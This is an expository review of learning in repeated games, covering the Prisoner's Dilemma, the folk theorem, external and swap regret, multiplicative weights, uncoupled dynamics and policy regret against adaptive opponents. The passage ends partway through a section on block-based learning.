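# Learning in Repeated Games: When Two Adapting Players Reach Policy Equilibria and When They Reach One-Shot Equilibria

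## One-shot games, repeated games and strategies that depend on history

A repeated game is one that the same players play many times, each able to see what the others did in earlier rounds. Two petrol stations that face each other across a road and reset their prices every morning are playing one. Game theorists have studied such games since the 1950s, mostly by asking which patterns of behaviour are stable once the players have adopted them. Economists and computer scientists also study players who have not yet settled on a pattern. Each player follows some rule for adjusting to experience, and the researcher asks what behaviour the two rules eventually lead to.

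Repetition matters because a move today can change what the other player does tomorrow. A gas station owner who considers only this morning's extra customers will usually cut the price, but the risk of a price war often deters an owner who looks further ahead. Equilibrium concepts also differ in whether they account for the other player's reaction to a deviation.

### The stage game

Game theorists call the single round that the players repeat the stage game, or one-shot game. The best-known example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two players either cooperates or defects without seeing the other's choice. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, use a version with these payoffs, the row player's first:

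| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 0.6, 0.6 | 0, 1.0 |
| **Defect** | 1.0, 0 | 0.2, 0.2 |

Defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. If the other cooperates, defecting yields 1.0 and cooperating yields 0.6. If the other defects, defecting yields 0.2 and cooperating yields 0. But if both defect, each gets 0.2, a third of the 0.6 each would get if both cooperated.

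A Nash equilibrium is a choice for each player, possibly randomised, such that neither gains by changing only their own choice. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of this stage game.

A coarse correlated equilibrium, a looser concept than Nash equilibrium, is a joint distribution over both players' actions from which neither player gains by switching to one fixed action while the other's play stays unchanged. The players' actions may be correlated, as they would be if both watched the same coin toss. In a Stag Hunt that Liu and colleagues also use, two hunters earn 1.0 each if both go for the stag and 0.5 each if both take a hare. If they split, the stag hunter gets 0.1 and the hare hunter 0.8. Suppose a fair coin toss sends both to the stag or both to the hare, so that each averages 0.75. A hunter who ignored the coin would average 0.55 by always going for the stag and 0.65 by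 always taking the hare. Both are below 0.75, so the coin toss is a coarse correlated equilibrium. It is not a Nash equilibrium, because that would require the hunters to choose independently.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the looser concept of coarse correlated equilibrium adds no new equilibria. Let p be the probability that both players cooperate and q the probability that the row player cooperates alone. The row player gains 0.4p + 0.2q by switching to constant defection. In equilibrium this gain cannot be positive, so p and q must both be zero. The same calculation applies to the column player, so all the probability must be on mutual defection. Coarse correlated equilibria matter for learning because average play approaches the set of them when every player keeps external regret low. A player's external regret is how much more the best fixed action would have earned if the opponent's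 actions had stayed the same.

### Histories, strategies and payoffs over time

A history is the record of both players' actions in earlier rounds. A history-dependent strategy, or policy, is a rule that gives the next action, or its probabilities, for each history. The rule has to cover every possible history, including those that could arise only if a player departed from their strategy. Each round of the Prisoner's Dilemma has four possible outcomes, so the number of possible histories quadruples every round, reaching just over a million after ten rounds.

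A memory-m strategy depends only on the last m rounds, which keeps the number of possible strategies manageable. With m = 1, a strategy consists of an opening move and a response to each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round, and there are sixteen ways to choose those responses without randomising. With m = 2, there are 65,536. Liu and colleagues use this restriction to turn a repeated game into a Markov game, in which play moves among a fixed number of states. Each state is a record of the last m rounds, and after each round the newest entry replaces the oldest.

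Tit-for-tat and permanent punishment recur throughout the literature. A player using tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous action, which takes a memory of one round. A player using permanent punishment, which economists call "grim trigger", cooperates until the other player defects and then defects in every later round. No fixed memory length m is enough for permanent punishment in that form, because a defection fifty rounds ago still determines what the player does now.

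To compare strategies in an infinitely repeated game, we need to reduce each stream of payoffs to a single number. With discounting, a payoff that arrives t rounds from now is multiplied by δ^t, where the discount factor δ lies between 0 and 1. Manea (2016), in *Repeated Games with Perfect Monitoring*, multiplies the discounted sum by 1 − δ, which puts it on the scale of the stage game, so a player who earns 0.6 in every round has an overall payoff of 0.6. The discount factor can represent patience or, as Benoît and Krishna (1999) point out in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, the probability that the game continues after each round. In the second case, the game lasts two rounds on average when δ = 0.5 and ten when δ = 0.9.

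The main alternative to discounting is the long-run average, the limit of the average payoff per round as the number of rounds grows. Payoffs from any finite number of rounds don't affect this limit, so a one-time gain is worth nothing.

A repeated-game equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which the players choose history-dependent strategies instead of single actions, and each strategy is a best reply to the other over the whole repeated game. A player considering a deviation therefore has to account for every later reaction it would cause. Subgame-perfect equilibrium is stricter because the strategies must remain best replies after every history, including histories that would not occur if both players followed their strategies. This excludes threats that a player would not want to carry out.

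If both players defect in every round regardless of history, neither can gain by cooperating at any point. Constant mutual defection is therefore a subgame-perfect equilibrium of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma for every discount factor. Repetition can add other equilibria but does not remove this one.

### How much patience cooperation needs

Suppose that both players, Ann and Bob, use permanent punishment. As long as neither defects, each earns 0.6 per round. If Ann defects she earns 1.0 in that round and at best 0.2 in every round afterwards, because Bob now defects for good. She does better to cooperate when

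0.6 ≥ (1 − δ) × 1.0 + δ × 0.2,

that is, when δ ≥ 0.5. Put differently, she gains 0.4 once and loses 0.4 in every later round, so the future has to weigh at least as much as the present. *Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, a set of lecture notes from Northwestern University, contains the same calculation for payoffs of 2, 1, 3 and 0, and the threshold there is also one half.

Permanent punishment as described so far is not subgame-perfect. Suppose Ann alone defected in the last round. Bob will now defect for ever, but Ann has not yet seen him defect, so her strategy has her cooperate once more, for a payoff of 0, before she starts defecting too. She would rather defect at once and get 0.2. In the lecture notes' corrected version, both players defect for ever after either one defects. After any defection the players then repeat the stage-game equilibrium, and the pair of strategies is subgame-perfect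 when δ is at least 0.5. A memory-1 rule also works, in which each player cooperates if both cooperated in the last round and otherwise defects.

Tit-for-tat is more forgiving, which gives Ann another way to cheat. If she defects for good, she again gets 1.0 followed by 0.2 in every later round, which beats cooperating only if δ is below 0.5. She could also defect once and then cooperate once. Bob punishes her in the round after her defection and then goes back to cooperating, so Ann earns 1.0 and then 0, and can start again. Steady cooperation over the same two rounds is worth 0.6 + 0.6δ, which is at least 1.0 only if δ ≥ 2/3. Longer runs of defection are less tempting. For example, defecting twice before cooperating again beats steady cooperation only if δ is below about 0.55. The pair of tit-for-tat strategies is therefore a repeated-game equilibrium when δ is at least 2/3, and alternating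 defection and cooperation is the deviation that sets this limit. With long-run averages, Ann gets 0.6 from cooperating, 0.5 from alternating and 0.2 from constant defection, so tit-for-tat is an equilibrium there too.

In the lecture notes, alternating and constant defection happen to give the same threshold, one half, because of the payoffs 2, 1, 3 and 0. With these payoffs, a lone defector and a lone cooperator together earn as much as one mutual cooperator and one mutual defector (3 + 0 = 2 + 1). In the version with 0.6 and 0.2, the corresponding sums are 1.0 and 0.8, which makes alternating more attractive than constant defection.

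This difference also determines whether tit-for-tat is subgame-perfect. To test this, it is enough to check that no player gains, after any history, by changing one move and then returning to the strategy. Two tit-for-tat players respond only to the previous round, so there are four cases to check. In each, Ann compares following tit-for-tat with changing only her next move.

| Last round | If Ann follows tit-for-tat | If Ann changes her next move | Following is at least as good when |
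|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | Mutual cooperation for ever | Ann and Bob take turns defecting, Ann first | δ ≥ 2/3 |
| Ann defected alone | They take turns defecting, Bob first | Mutual defection for ever | δ ≥ 0.25 |
| Bob defected alone | They take turns defecting, Ann first | Mutual cooperation for ever | δ ≤ 2/3 |
| Both defected | Mutual defection for ever | They take turns defecting, Bob first | δ ≤ 0.25 |

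After mutual defection, tit-for-tat gives both players 0.2 in every later round. If Ann cooperates once instead, Bob copies her, and she earns 0, 1.0, 0, 1.0 and so on, which is worth δ/(1 + δ) per round. That exceeds 0.2 whenever δ exceeds 0.25. Every discount factor high enough to deter the first defection is above this threshold, so a player in mutual defection would do better by cooperating once than by continuing to defect, and no value of δ passes all four tests.

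Kalai, Samet and Stanford (1988), in *A Note on Reactive Equilibria in the Discounted Prisoner's Dilemma*, worked out exactly when a pair of tit-for-tat strategies is subgame perfect. If payoffs are rescaled so that mutual defection is worth 0 and mutual cooperation 1, a lone defector must get 1/(1 − δ) and a lone cooperator −δ/(1 − δ), where δ is the discount factor. The lecture-note payoffs meet both conditions only at δ = 1/2. With payoffs of 0.6 for mutual cooperation, 0.2 for mutual defection, 1.0 for a lone defector and 0 for a lone cooperator, the rescaled figures are 2 and −0.5. The first requires δ = 1/2 and the second δ = 1/3, so no discount factor satisfies both.

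Their main result is broader and concerns strategies they call reactive, which depend only on the opponent's past moves. If one player uses a reactive strategy without randomising, and the pair of strategies stays subgame-perfect over some interval of the other player's discount factor, however small, then both players defect in every round. Cooperation that is both subgame-perfect and robust to small changes in patience therefore requires players to respond to their own past defections too, as they do in the repaired version of permanent punishment.

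Kalai and colleagues concluded that reactive equilibria other than constant defection are not reasonable solutions to the discounted game. Tit-for-tat is nonetheless well regarded because of its success in the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournament. *The evolution of cooperation* (1981), which Axelrod wrote with the biologist William Hamilton, uses a tournament and a model from evolutionary theory to argue that reciprocity can get started among uncooperative players, do well against many other strategies and resist invasion once established. The two findings are compatible because subgame perfection concerns what fully calculating players would do after a lapse, while a tournament measures how a fixed rule scores against other fixed rules. Neither involves two players who revise their strategies in response to each other.

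### The folk theorem

Repetition can also sustain outcomes other than mutual cooperation. Ann and Bob could agree to take turns at defecting alone, with permanent mutual defection as the penalty for missing a turn. Whoever is due to cooperate gets 0 now and 1.0 in the next round, with the two payoffs alternating after that, but would get 0.2 in every round by refusing. The arrangement is an equilibrium for δ ≥ 0.25, which includes some discount factors too low for any threat to sustain cooperation in every round.

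The folk theorem, so called because game theorists knew it long before anyone published it, describes the full range of equilibrium payoffs. A pair of payoffs is feasible if it is a weighted average of the payoffs in the stage game's cells. A player's minimax value is the lowest payoff the other player can hold them to when they foresee the other's strategy and reply as well as possible. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the other player does the most damage by defecting, and the best reply is to defect too, so the minimax value is 0.2. No equilibrium can give a player less, since constant defection guarantees that much.

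According to the theorem, for every feasible pair of payoffs that gives each player more than 0.2, some subgame-perfect equilibrium yields exactly those payoffs whenever the discount factor is close enough to 1. With the payoffs above, these pairs fill a four-sided region with corners at (0.2, 0.2), (0.6, 0.6), and roughly (0.87, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.87). One player can therefore receive more than four times as much as the other in equilibrium.

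In the Prisoner's Dilemma the proof is short. *Repeated Games* (Manea, 2016) presents a version, proved by James Friedman in 1971, in which players threaten to punish a deviator by returning to a Nash equilibrium of the stage game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that equilibrium already gives each player the minimax payoff, so no harsher punishment exists. To reach payoffs that lie between the cells of the matrix, the players can let a public random signal decide which cell to play in each round. Other stage games may require a punishment that is not itself an equilibrium and that lowers the punisher's own payoff. Benoît and Krishna handle this by punishing harshly for a limited number of rounds, then moving to a path on which a player who was at fault gets a lower payoff than one who was not.

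For each target, the proof constructs a pair of strategies that produces it, then checks that neither player, knowing the other's strategy, wants to deviate. It does not explain how the players learned those strategies or why they would settle on this target when infinitely many others are possible. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *Equilibria of Infinitely Repeated Games*, count it as an advantage that the theorem characterises the achievable payoffs without enumerating the equilibria, but this is also a weakness for predicting behaviour. At δ = 0.9, constant defection and constant cooperation are both equilibrium outcomes. Benoît and Krishna describe the set of equilibrium outcomes as "essentially unrestricted" when players give enough weight to the future, and more patience only makes the set larger.

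Learners also lack information that the proof assumes. They see the opponent's actions but not how the opponent would have responded to histories that did not occur, and those responses sustain a repeated-game equilibrium. Computing an equilibrium is easier than learning one. Liu and colleagues cite a 2003 algorithm by Michael Littman and Peter Stone that finds an equilibrium of any infinitely repeated two-player game in polynomial time, but the algorithm takes the whole payoff matrix as input and sets both players' strategies together.

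### Games with a known last round

A fixed and commonly known end changes the result. In the last of T rounds, there are no later rounds to influence, so both players defect whatever has happened before. In the round before that, both know that mutual defection will follow regardless, so cooperating gains them nothing later and they defect again. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. Liu and colleagues credit Benoit and Krishna's *Finitely Repeated Games* (1985) with the general result that when the stage game has a unique Nash equilibrium, the only subgame-perfect equilibrium of its finite repetition is to play that equilibrium in every round.

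In the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, players never cooperate in equilibrium, even when the equilibrium need not be subgame perfect. If they did, there would be a last round in which some player cooperates with positive probability. That player could gain at least 0.2 by defecting in that round, and could then defect until the end without losing anything, because each remaining round would have given a payoff of 0.2 anyway.

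The unravelling depends on the stage game having a unique equilibrium, and the main result of the 1985 paper is a folk theorem for long finite games. If each player has two different equilibrium payoffs in the stage game, the players can end a long game with the better equilibrium as a reward or the worse one as a punishment. This supports almost any feasible payoff above the minimax value in the earlier rounds. The Stag Hunt meets this condition because its equilibrium payoffs are 1.0 and 0.5. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem* (Smith, 1995) shows that a weaker condition is enough. Only one player needs two equilibrium payoffs, provided that the threat of the worse one can induce that player to act in ways that create a payoff difference for a second player, and so on through the group.

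The distinction between finite and infinite games is less sharp than these results suggest. Liu and colleagues show that in a T-round Prisoner's Dilemma without discounting, the most profitable deviation from mutual tit-for-tat is to defect only in the final round, which gains 0.4 in total. Over a thousand rounds, that is 0.0004 per round, so mutual tit-for-tat is nearly an equilibrium of a long finite game, and a player willing to forgo such a small average gain may well stick to it.

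Infinite repetition does not guarantee cooperation. Benoît and Krishna consider a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 2 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, −3 for a lone cooperator and x for a lone defector. The discount factor δ falls towards one half as the rounds pass. At x = 4, sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible payoff above the minimax value. At x = 5, constant defection is the only equilibrium, however patient the players are at the start. Permanent punishment deters a lone defector only if δ is at least 0.5 when x = 4, but at least 0.6 when x = 5. When x = 5, δ eventually drops below 0.6, and cooperation unravels backwards from that point.

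### The question about learners

Two players begin a repeated game without knowing each other's strategies, and each adjusts by some learning rule. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, their play may settle on mutual defection, the only one-shot equilibrium. It may settle on an equilibrium of the repeated game, which could be steady cooperation, taking turns, or again mutual defection. It may reach a policy equilibrium, a concept that Arora, Dinitz, Marinov and Mohri introduced in 2018 for players who consider how the opponent would react to their switching to one fixed action. It may also reach none of these. The question is which learning rules lead to which of these outcomes, against which opponents, and under what conditions.

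## Learning with external regret and the one-shot equilibria it reaches

Most theory about learning in repeated games measures a player's success by external regret. Suppose Ann has played T rounds against Bob, choosing action a_t in round t while Bob chose b_t. Her external regret is

R_T = max over a of [u(a, b_1) + … + u(a, b_T)] − [u(a_1, b_1) + … + u(a_T, b_T)],

where u is her payoff in the stage game. The first bracket is the total that one fixed action a would have earned against the moves Bob actually made, and the second is what Ann did earn. Her regret vanishes if R_T / T falls to zero or below as T grows. A learning rule has "no regret" if this happens against every possible opponent.

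In the Prisoner's Dilemma the best fixed action is always defection, which makes regret easy to calculate. Each round in which Ann cooperates adds 0.4 to her regret if Bob also cooperates and 0.2 if he defects, while rounds in which she defects add nothing.

### Multiplicative weights

The simplest learning rule is to play whichever action would have earned the most so far. Hartline (2026) calls this "follow the leader" in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* and shows that it can fail badly against an adversary who can predict Ann's next move. In each round, the adversary can set the payoffs so that this move earns 0 and her other action earns 1. Ann then earns nothing, although playing one of her two actions every round would have earned her 1 in at least half the rounds. An adversary can do the same to any rule that does not randomise.

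Two players can also fail in this way without an adversary. *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play* (Viossat and Zapechelnyuk, 2012) describes a game in which both players get 0 unless they choose the same action. Their payoffs are 1 and √2 if they match on one action, and √2 and 1 if they match on the other. If they start on different actions and each plays a best reply to the other's average past play, they always switch at the same moment and never match. Each player's regret stays at or above 0.58 per round.

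Multiplicative weights, also called Hedge or exponential weights, avoids this by randomising. For each action, the player keeps a running total of what that action would have earned so far. When payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the action's weight is (1 + ε) raised to the power of this total, where ε is a learning rate the player chooses. The player picks an action at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights, then sees the opponent's move and updates the totals. Actions that would have done well become more likely, but no action's probability ever reaches zero.

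Suppose Ann and Bob both use this rule in the Prisoner's Dilemma with ε = 1, so that every point of payoff doubles a weight. To keep luck out of the example, let each of them add up expected payoffs, given the other's current probabilities. Both start with equal weights, and their play stays identical:

| Round | Each cooperates with probability | Expected payoff from cooperating | Expected payoff from defecting | New weight on cooperating | New weight on defecting |
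|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 1.23 | 1.52 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.56 | 1.48 | 2.23 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.52 | 1.75 | 3.20 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.48 | 2.03 | 4.47 |

Defecting earns at least 0.2 more than cooperating in every round, so its weight relative to cooperating grows by at least 15% each time. The probability of cooperating falls to 0.16 in round 10 and 0.04 in round 20. Each player's regret adds up to a little more than 1, however long they play.

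A learning rate of 1 works here because one action is always better, but a player facing an arbitrary opponent needs a smaller rate. For n rounds, k actions and payoffs of at most h, Hartline sets the learning rate ε to √(ln k / n) and shows that expected regret per round is then at most 2h√(ln k / n). With two actions and payoffs up to 1, this bound is 0.053 per round over 1,000 rounds and 0.017 over 10,000. A player who sees only their own payoff, not what the other action would have earned, can still have vanishing regret by occasionally trying every action. The best bound Hartline cites for this case is about 0.10 per round over 1,000 rounds.

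### Why average play approaches coarse correlated equilibrium

The link between regret and equilibrium takes only a few lines to prove. Let z_T(a, b) be the share of the first T rounds in which Ann played a and Bob played b. Ann's regret per round for not having always played a′ is

the sum over all a and b of z_T(a, b) × [u(a′, b) − u(a, b)].

Suppose a mediator picks one of the T past rounds at random and tells each player to repeat what they did in it. The sum above is Ann's average gain from ignoring the mediator and playing a′. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, neither player can gain by such a switch. If both players have regret of at most r per round, neither can gain more than r. As r falls to zero, average play therefore gets arbitrarily close to the set of coarse correlated equilibria. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk point out that it need not settle on a single equilibrium in the set.

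The speed of convergence depends on the rules the players use. If each player's regret after T rounds is of order √T, as with multiplicative weights, the remaining gain from switching shrinks like 1/√T. Players can do better if they all use a suitable rule, because their payoffs then change gradually and last round's payoffs are a good forecast of the next round's. *Multiplicative Optimism for Constant Regret in Games* (Soleymani and Piliouras, 2026) proves that a rule based on this forecast keeps each player's total regret below a constant, however many rounds they play. For two players with two actions each, the constant is about 366. The general bound for multiplicative weights is lower than that until roughly round 50,000, so the new bound is better only in longer games. The proof also assumes that players see the exact expected payoff of every action.

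Swap regret is a stricter measure that allows a separate replacement for each of Ann's actions, such as "whenever I played Paper, play Rock instead", rather than a single replacement for everything she did. If both players have vanishing swap regret, average play approaches the set of correlated equilibria, in which neither player wants to disobey the mediator even after hearing their own recommendation.

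Hartline illustrates the difference with a version of Rock-Paper-Scissors in which a win gives 1, a loss gives −1 and a tie gives both players −6. Suppose the players alternate between Scissors against Paper and Paper against Scissors. Each averages 0, and no fixed action would do better, because always playing Paper or always playing Scissors would lead to ties in half the rounds, and always playing Rock would also average 0. External regret is therefore zero. But a player who is told to play Paper knows that the other has Scissors and would rather play Rock. Replacing Paper with Rock every time would gain 1 per round on average, so swap regret is high.

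Low swap regret is not much harder to achieve than low external regret. In Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour's method, a player with k actions runs k copies of an external-regret rule, one for each action. The player then chooses action probabilities that stay the same when each copy redistributes its own action's probability. Swap regret is at most k times the regret of a single copy. The difference between swap and external regret also affects how far an opponent can exploit the learner, as a later section discusses. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, however, the two are equal because the only useful replacement is to defect instead of cooperating.

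### Mutual defection, and the regret of tit-for-tat

Mutual defection is the only coarse correlated equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma, so if two players have vanishing external regret, the share of rounds in which both defect must approach 1. Suppose both cooperate in a share p of the rounds, Ann alone cooperates in a share q_A, and Bob alone in a share q_B. Their regrets per round then add up to 0.8p + 0.2(q_A + q_B). If neither player's regret exceeds r, p + q_A + q_B is at most 10r. For example, if each player has a regret of 0.01 per round, they defect together in at least 90% of the rounds.

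The conclusion holds even if only one player learns. Liu and colleagues note that any player with vanishing external regret must cooperate in a vanishing share of rounds, whoever the opponent is. Suppose Ann uses multiplicative weights and Bob plays tit-for-tat. Ann drifts towards defection, Bob copies her, and both end up earning 0.2 a round. Ann's regret falls to zero, although she could have earned 0.6 a round by cooperating throughout.

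Two tit-for-tat players have the opposite problem. They cooperate in every round and earn 0.6 each, yet both have high external regret. Against Bob's 100 cooperative moves, constant defection would have earned Ann 1.0 a round, so her regret is 0.4 a round, or 40 in total. But if she had defected throughout, Bob would have cooperated once and then defected 99 times, and she would have earned 1.0 + 99 × 0.2 = 20.8 instead of 60. The switch would have lowered her total by 39.2, although external regret counts it as a gain of 40.

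Liu and colleagues trace this to the comparator, the alternative play against which external regret measures a player. The formula changes Ann's actions but leaves Bob's moves b_1, …, b_T as they were, which assumes that Bob would not have reacted. This assumption is harmless in many of the problems for which researchers developed these algorithms, such as choosing a road, where one commuter's choice today has almost no effect on tomorrow's traffic. But when two players watch each other, it ignores the reactions that make cooperation worthwhile. The theorems about multiplicative weights still hold against an opponent who reacts, but low regret no longer means that Ann did nearly as well as she could have. Policy regret, the subject of the next section, uses a comparator that includes the opponent's reaction.

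### How much the guarantee covers in the stage game

Even if only the stage game matters, vanishing external regret constrains only average play, and the players' current strategies may never settle. In the Rock-Paper-Scissors game where ties are penalized, if the players take turns switching to the best reply to the other's last move, they cycle forever through the six pairs of actions that avoid a tie. Their average play approaches a correlated equilibrium, but their actions never converge.

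Cycling is common even in two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The average strategies of two low-regret players approach a Nash equilibrium in these games, but their current strategies may not. *Disc Game Dynamics* (Lechon-Alonso, Dennehy and colleagues, 2025) reviews how the current strategies behave under the replicator dynamic, the continuous-time counterpart of multiplicative weights. If the equilibrium gives every action some probability, the strategies circle it at a constant distance, and in discrete steps they spiral away from it. If multiplicative weights also uses a forecast of the next round's payoffs, the current strategies converge in zero-sum games. However, *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) cites a proof that this convergence can be arbitrarily slow.

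Viossat and Zapechelnyuk showed that some coarse correlated equilibria use only strictly dominated actions, meaning actions for which another action is better whatever the opponent does. Suppose two friends each choose one of two cafés and whether to arrive on time or late. Each gets 1 if they pick the same café and 0 if not, and arriving late lowers a player's payoff by 1/3. Arriving late is therefore strictly dominated. If one coin flip chooses the café for both friends and they always arrive late, each gets 2/3. A friend who instead always went to one fixed café on time would meet the other only half the time and average 1/2. The arrangement is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium, and each friend's regret is negative.

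This does not happen in the Prisoner's Dilemma because one fixed action, defection, is better than every other action. In the café game, no single fixed action does better than being late at whichever café the coin picks. The mistake does show up as swap regret, because replacing "late at the first café" with "on time at the first café" always gains 1/3.

This is a weakness of the definition more than of the usual algorithms. Under multiplicative weights, the weight on arriving late at a café shrinks by a constant factor each round relative to arriving on time, so the friends would soon stop being late. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk also proved that under a large class of no-regret rules, a player's choices are close to best replies to the opponent's average past play. They used this to prove convergence to Nash equilibria in some families of games, including those solvable by eliminating dominated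 actions one after another. Knowing which rule two players use therefore lets us rule out much more than knowing only that they have low regret.

### Uncoupled learning and Nash equilibrium

All the rules above are uncoupled, which means that a player's adjustments depend on what the others do and on the player's own payoffs, but not on the others' payoffs. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, studied uncoupled rules in which each player's strategy changes smoothly over time as a function of everyone's current strategies. They proved that no such rule converges to Nash equilibrium in every game, even among games with a single equilibrium.

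One of their counterexamples has three players with two actions each. Player 1 wants to differ from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. In the only equilibrium, each player chooses each action with probability 1/2. Suppose an uncoupled rule led to the equilibrium in this game and in all similar ones. A slight change to player 3's payoffs moves player 1's equilibrium probability to some nearby value y and leaves the other two at 1/2. In the altered game, player 1 must stay at y when the others are at 1/2, because that is the equilibrium. Player 1 cannot see player 3's payoffs, so player 1 must also stay at y in the original game when the others are at 1/2.

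The same holds for every y near 1/2 and for each of the three players, so near the equilibrium no player's own deviation creates any pull back towards 1/2. The matrix that describes small movements around the equilibrium therefore has only zeros on its diagonal. A matrix's eigenvalues have the same sum as its diagonal entries, so here they sum to zero. If the equilibrium were stable, as assumed, every eigenvalue would have a negative real part and the sum would be negative, which is a contradiction.

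The theorem does not rule out mutual defection by Ann and Bob. Hart and Mas-Colell list several families of games in which uncoupled rules do reach Nash equilibrium, including games solvable by eliminating dominated actions. They also note that uncoupled rules can reach correlated equilibria in general.

Hart and Mas-Colell later showed, in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, that uncoupled players who experiment at random and remember the last two rounds can reach a pure Nash equilibrium of the stage game with probability 1 whenever one exists. Remembering only one round is not enough in general, according to a survey of these results in *Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning* (Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Xiong, 2026). The survey also covers a 2023 theorem by Jason Milionis and others that in some games every learning dynamic,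 uncoupled or not, fails to reach equilibrium from some starting points. The theorem depends on its assumptions, because a rule that moves straight toward one fixed Nash equilibrium reaches it in every game. But *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026) proves that computing a single step of this rule is as hard as computing the equilibrium itself.

*Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (Toonsi and Shamma, 2026) changes a different assumption of the 2003 theorem. In Hart and Mas-Colell's model, only the players' current strategies evolve. Toonsi and Shamma give players extra internal variables, such as a smoothed record of recent payoffs from which a player can extrapolate the trend. The players still know nothing about each other's payoffs. The extra variables add entries to the matrix of small movements, so its diagonal no longer has to sum to zero.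 Earlier work had used such a rule to reach the equilibrium in the 2003 counterexample.

Toonsi and Shamma proved more generally that if an equilibrium gives every action some probability and is isolated in a precise sense that holds in almost all games, some higher-order uncoupled rule converges to it from nearby starting points. The rule also keeps working if the payoffs change slightly. The 2003 obstacle therefore came from combining uncoupled learning with limits on what players could keep track of.

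The new result guarantees convergence only from starting points near the equilibrium, and which rule works depends on the game. Toonsi and Shamma describe two four-player games with the same payoff matrices and the same equilibrium. In one, the players influence each other in a ring, and in the other they interact in two separate pairs. No higher-order rule that meets some mild conditions is stable at the equilibrium in both games.

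Some equilibria are also reachable only if a player's internal variables are unstable on their own. A sensible learner should at least find the best reply to an opponent whose behaviour never changes, and a player using a learning rule with this instability may fail to do so. The target in all this work is still a Nash equilibrium of the stage game, so a successful higher-order learner would also defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

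## Policy regret, which counts the opponent's reaction

Learners with low external regret defect against tit-for-tat because external regret compares Ann's payoff with what other actions would have earned her if Bob's actions had stayed the same. Policy regret compares it with what she would have earned if Bob had reacted to her changed actions.

### The two formulas side by side

Suppose Bob's move in round t depends on Ann's last m actions:

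b_t = g_t(a_{t−m}, …, a_{t−1}).

The reaction function g_t may differ from round to round. Tit-for-tat is the case m = 1 in which g_t simply returns Ann's last action. Writing Σ for the sum over all T rounds, the two regrets are

external regret = max over a of Σ u(a, g_t(a_{t−m}, …, a_{t−1})) − Σ u(a_t, b_t),

policy regret = max over a of Σ u(a, g_t(a, …, a)) − Σ u(a_t, b_t).

The formulas for external regret and policy regret have the same last term, which is what Ann actually earned. In the first term of each, Ann plays the fixed action a, and only the input to Bob's reaction function differs. External regret uses the actions Ann actually took, while policy regret uses m copies of a, as if she had played a all along. If Bob ignores the past, the two formulas are the same.

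Over 100 rounds against tit-for-tat, constant cooperation has an external regret of 40 and a policy regret of 0. Constant defection has an external regret of 0 and a policy regret of 39.2.

The idea comes from information theory. Merhav, Ordentlich and colleagues (2002), in *On Sequential Strategies for Loss Functions with Memory*, studied decisions that have long-term effects and decisions that incur a loss when changed. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, introduced the name "policy regret" and pointed out that a learner can lower her external regret in two ways. Ann can earn more, or she can steer Bob into moves against which every fixed action does badly. Constant defection against tit-for-tat lowers her regret in the second way, because Bob defects in response and even the best fixed action then earns only 0.2 a round.

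Policy regret is limited because it still compares the learner only with playing a single fixed action. Suppose Bob defects only after Ann has defected twice in a row. Ann would earn 0.8 a round by alternating defection and cooperation, but if she always cooperates and earns 0.6, she has no policy regret.

The theory also defines memory only in terms of Ann's actions. Liu and colleagues point out that a strategy based on both players' last moves can keep responding to a single defection indefinitely. If Bob cooperates only when both players cooperated in the last round, one defection by Ann makes him defect, and his own defection then keeps him defecting. He needs to remember only one round, but his play depends on all of Ann's past actions. No learner can guarantee low policy regret against every opponent with unlimited memory, as a later section explains.

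### Holding each action for a block of rounds

Ann cannot see most of the payoffs in the policy-regret benchmark. To find out how Bob treats a player who has defected for m rounds, she has to defect for m rounds. Arora, Dekel and Tewari therefore divide the game into blocks of B rounds, with B larger than m. An ordinary learning algorithm chooses one action at the start of each block, and Ann plays it throughout. At the end, the algorithm receives only Ann's average payoff over the block.

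Suppose the algorithm's external regret over J rounds is at most √J, ignoring constants. Each block counts as one round for the algorithm, so over T/B blocks its regret in block-average payoffs is at most √(T/B). Multiplying by the block length B gives a bound of √(TB) in ordinary payoffs.

This figure compares Ann's play with holding some action a in each block, taking the earlier blocks as they really were. In the first m rounds of a block, Bob may still be reacting to the previous one. After that he has seen only a for m rounds, so he moves exactly as he would if Ann had played a from the start. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, so the two benchmarks differ by at most m per block, or mT/B over the whole game. Therefore

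policy regret ≤ √(TB) + mT/B,

plus at most B for an unfinished last block. Longer blocks give the algorithm fewer chances to learn, and shorter ones expose more rounds to Bob's old reactions. For T = 1,000,000 and m = 1:

| Block length B | √(TB) | mT/B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,162 | 100,000 | 103,162 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| 1,000 | 31,623 | 1,000 | 32,623 |

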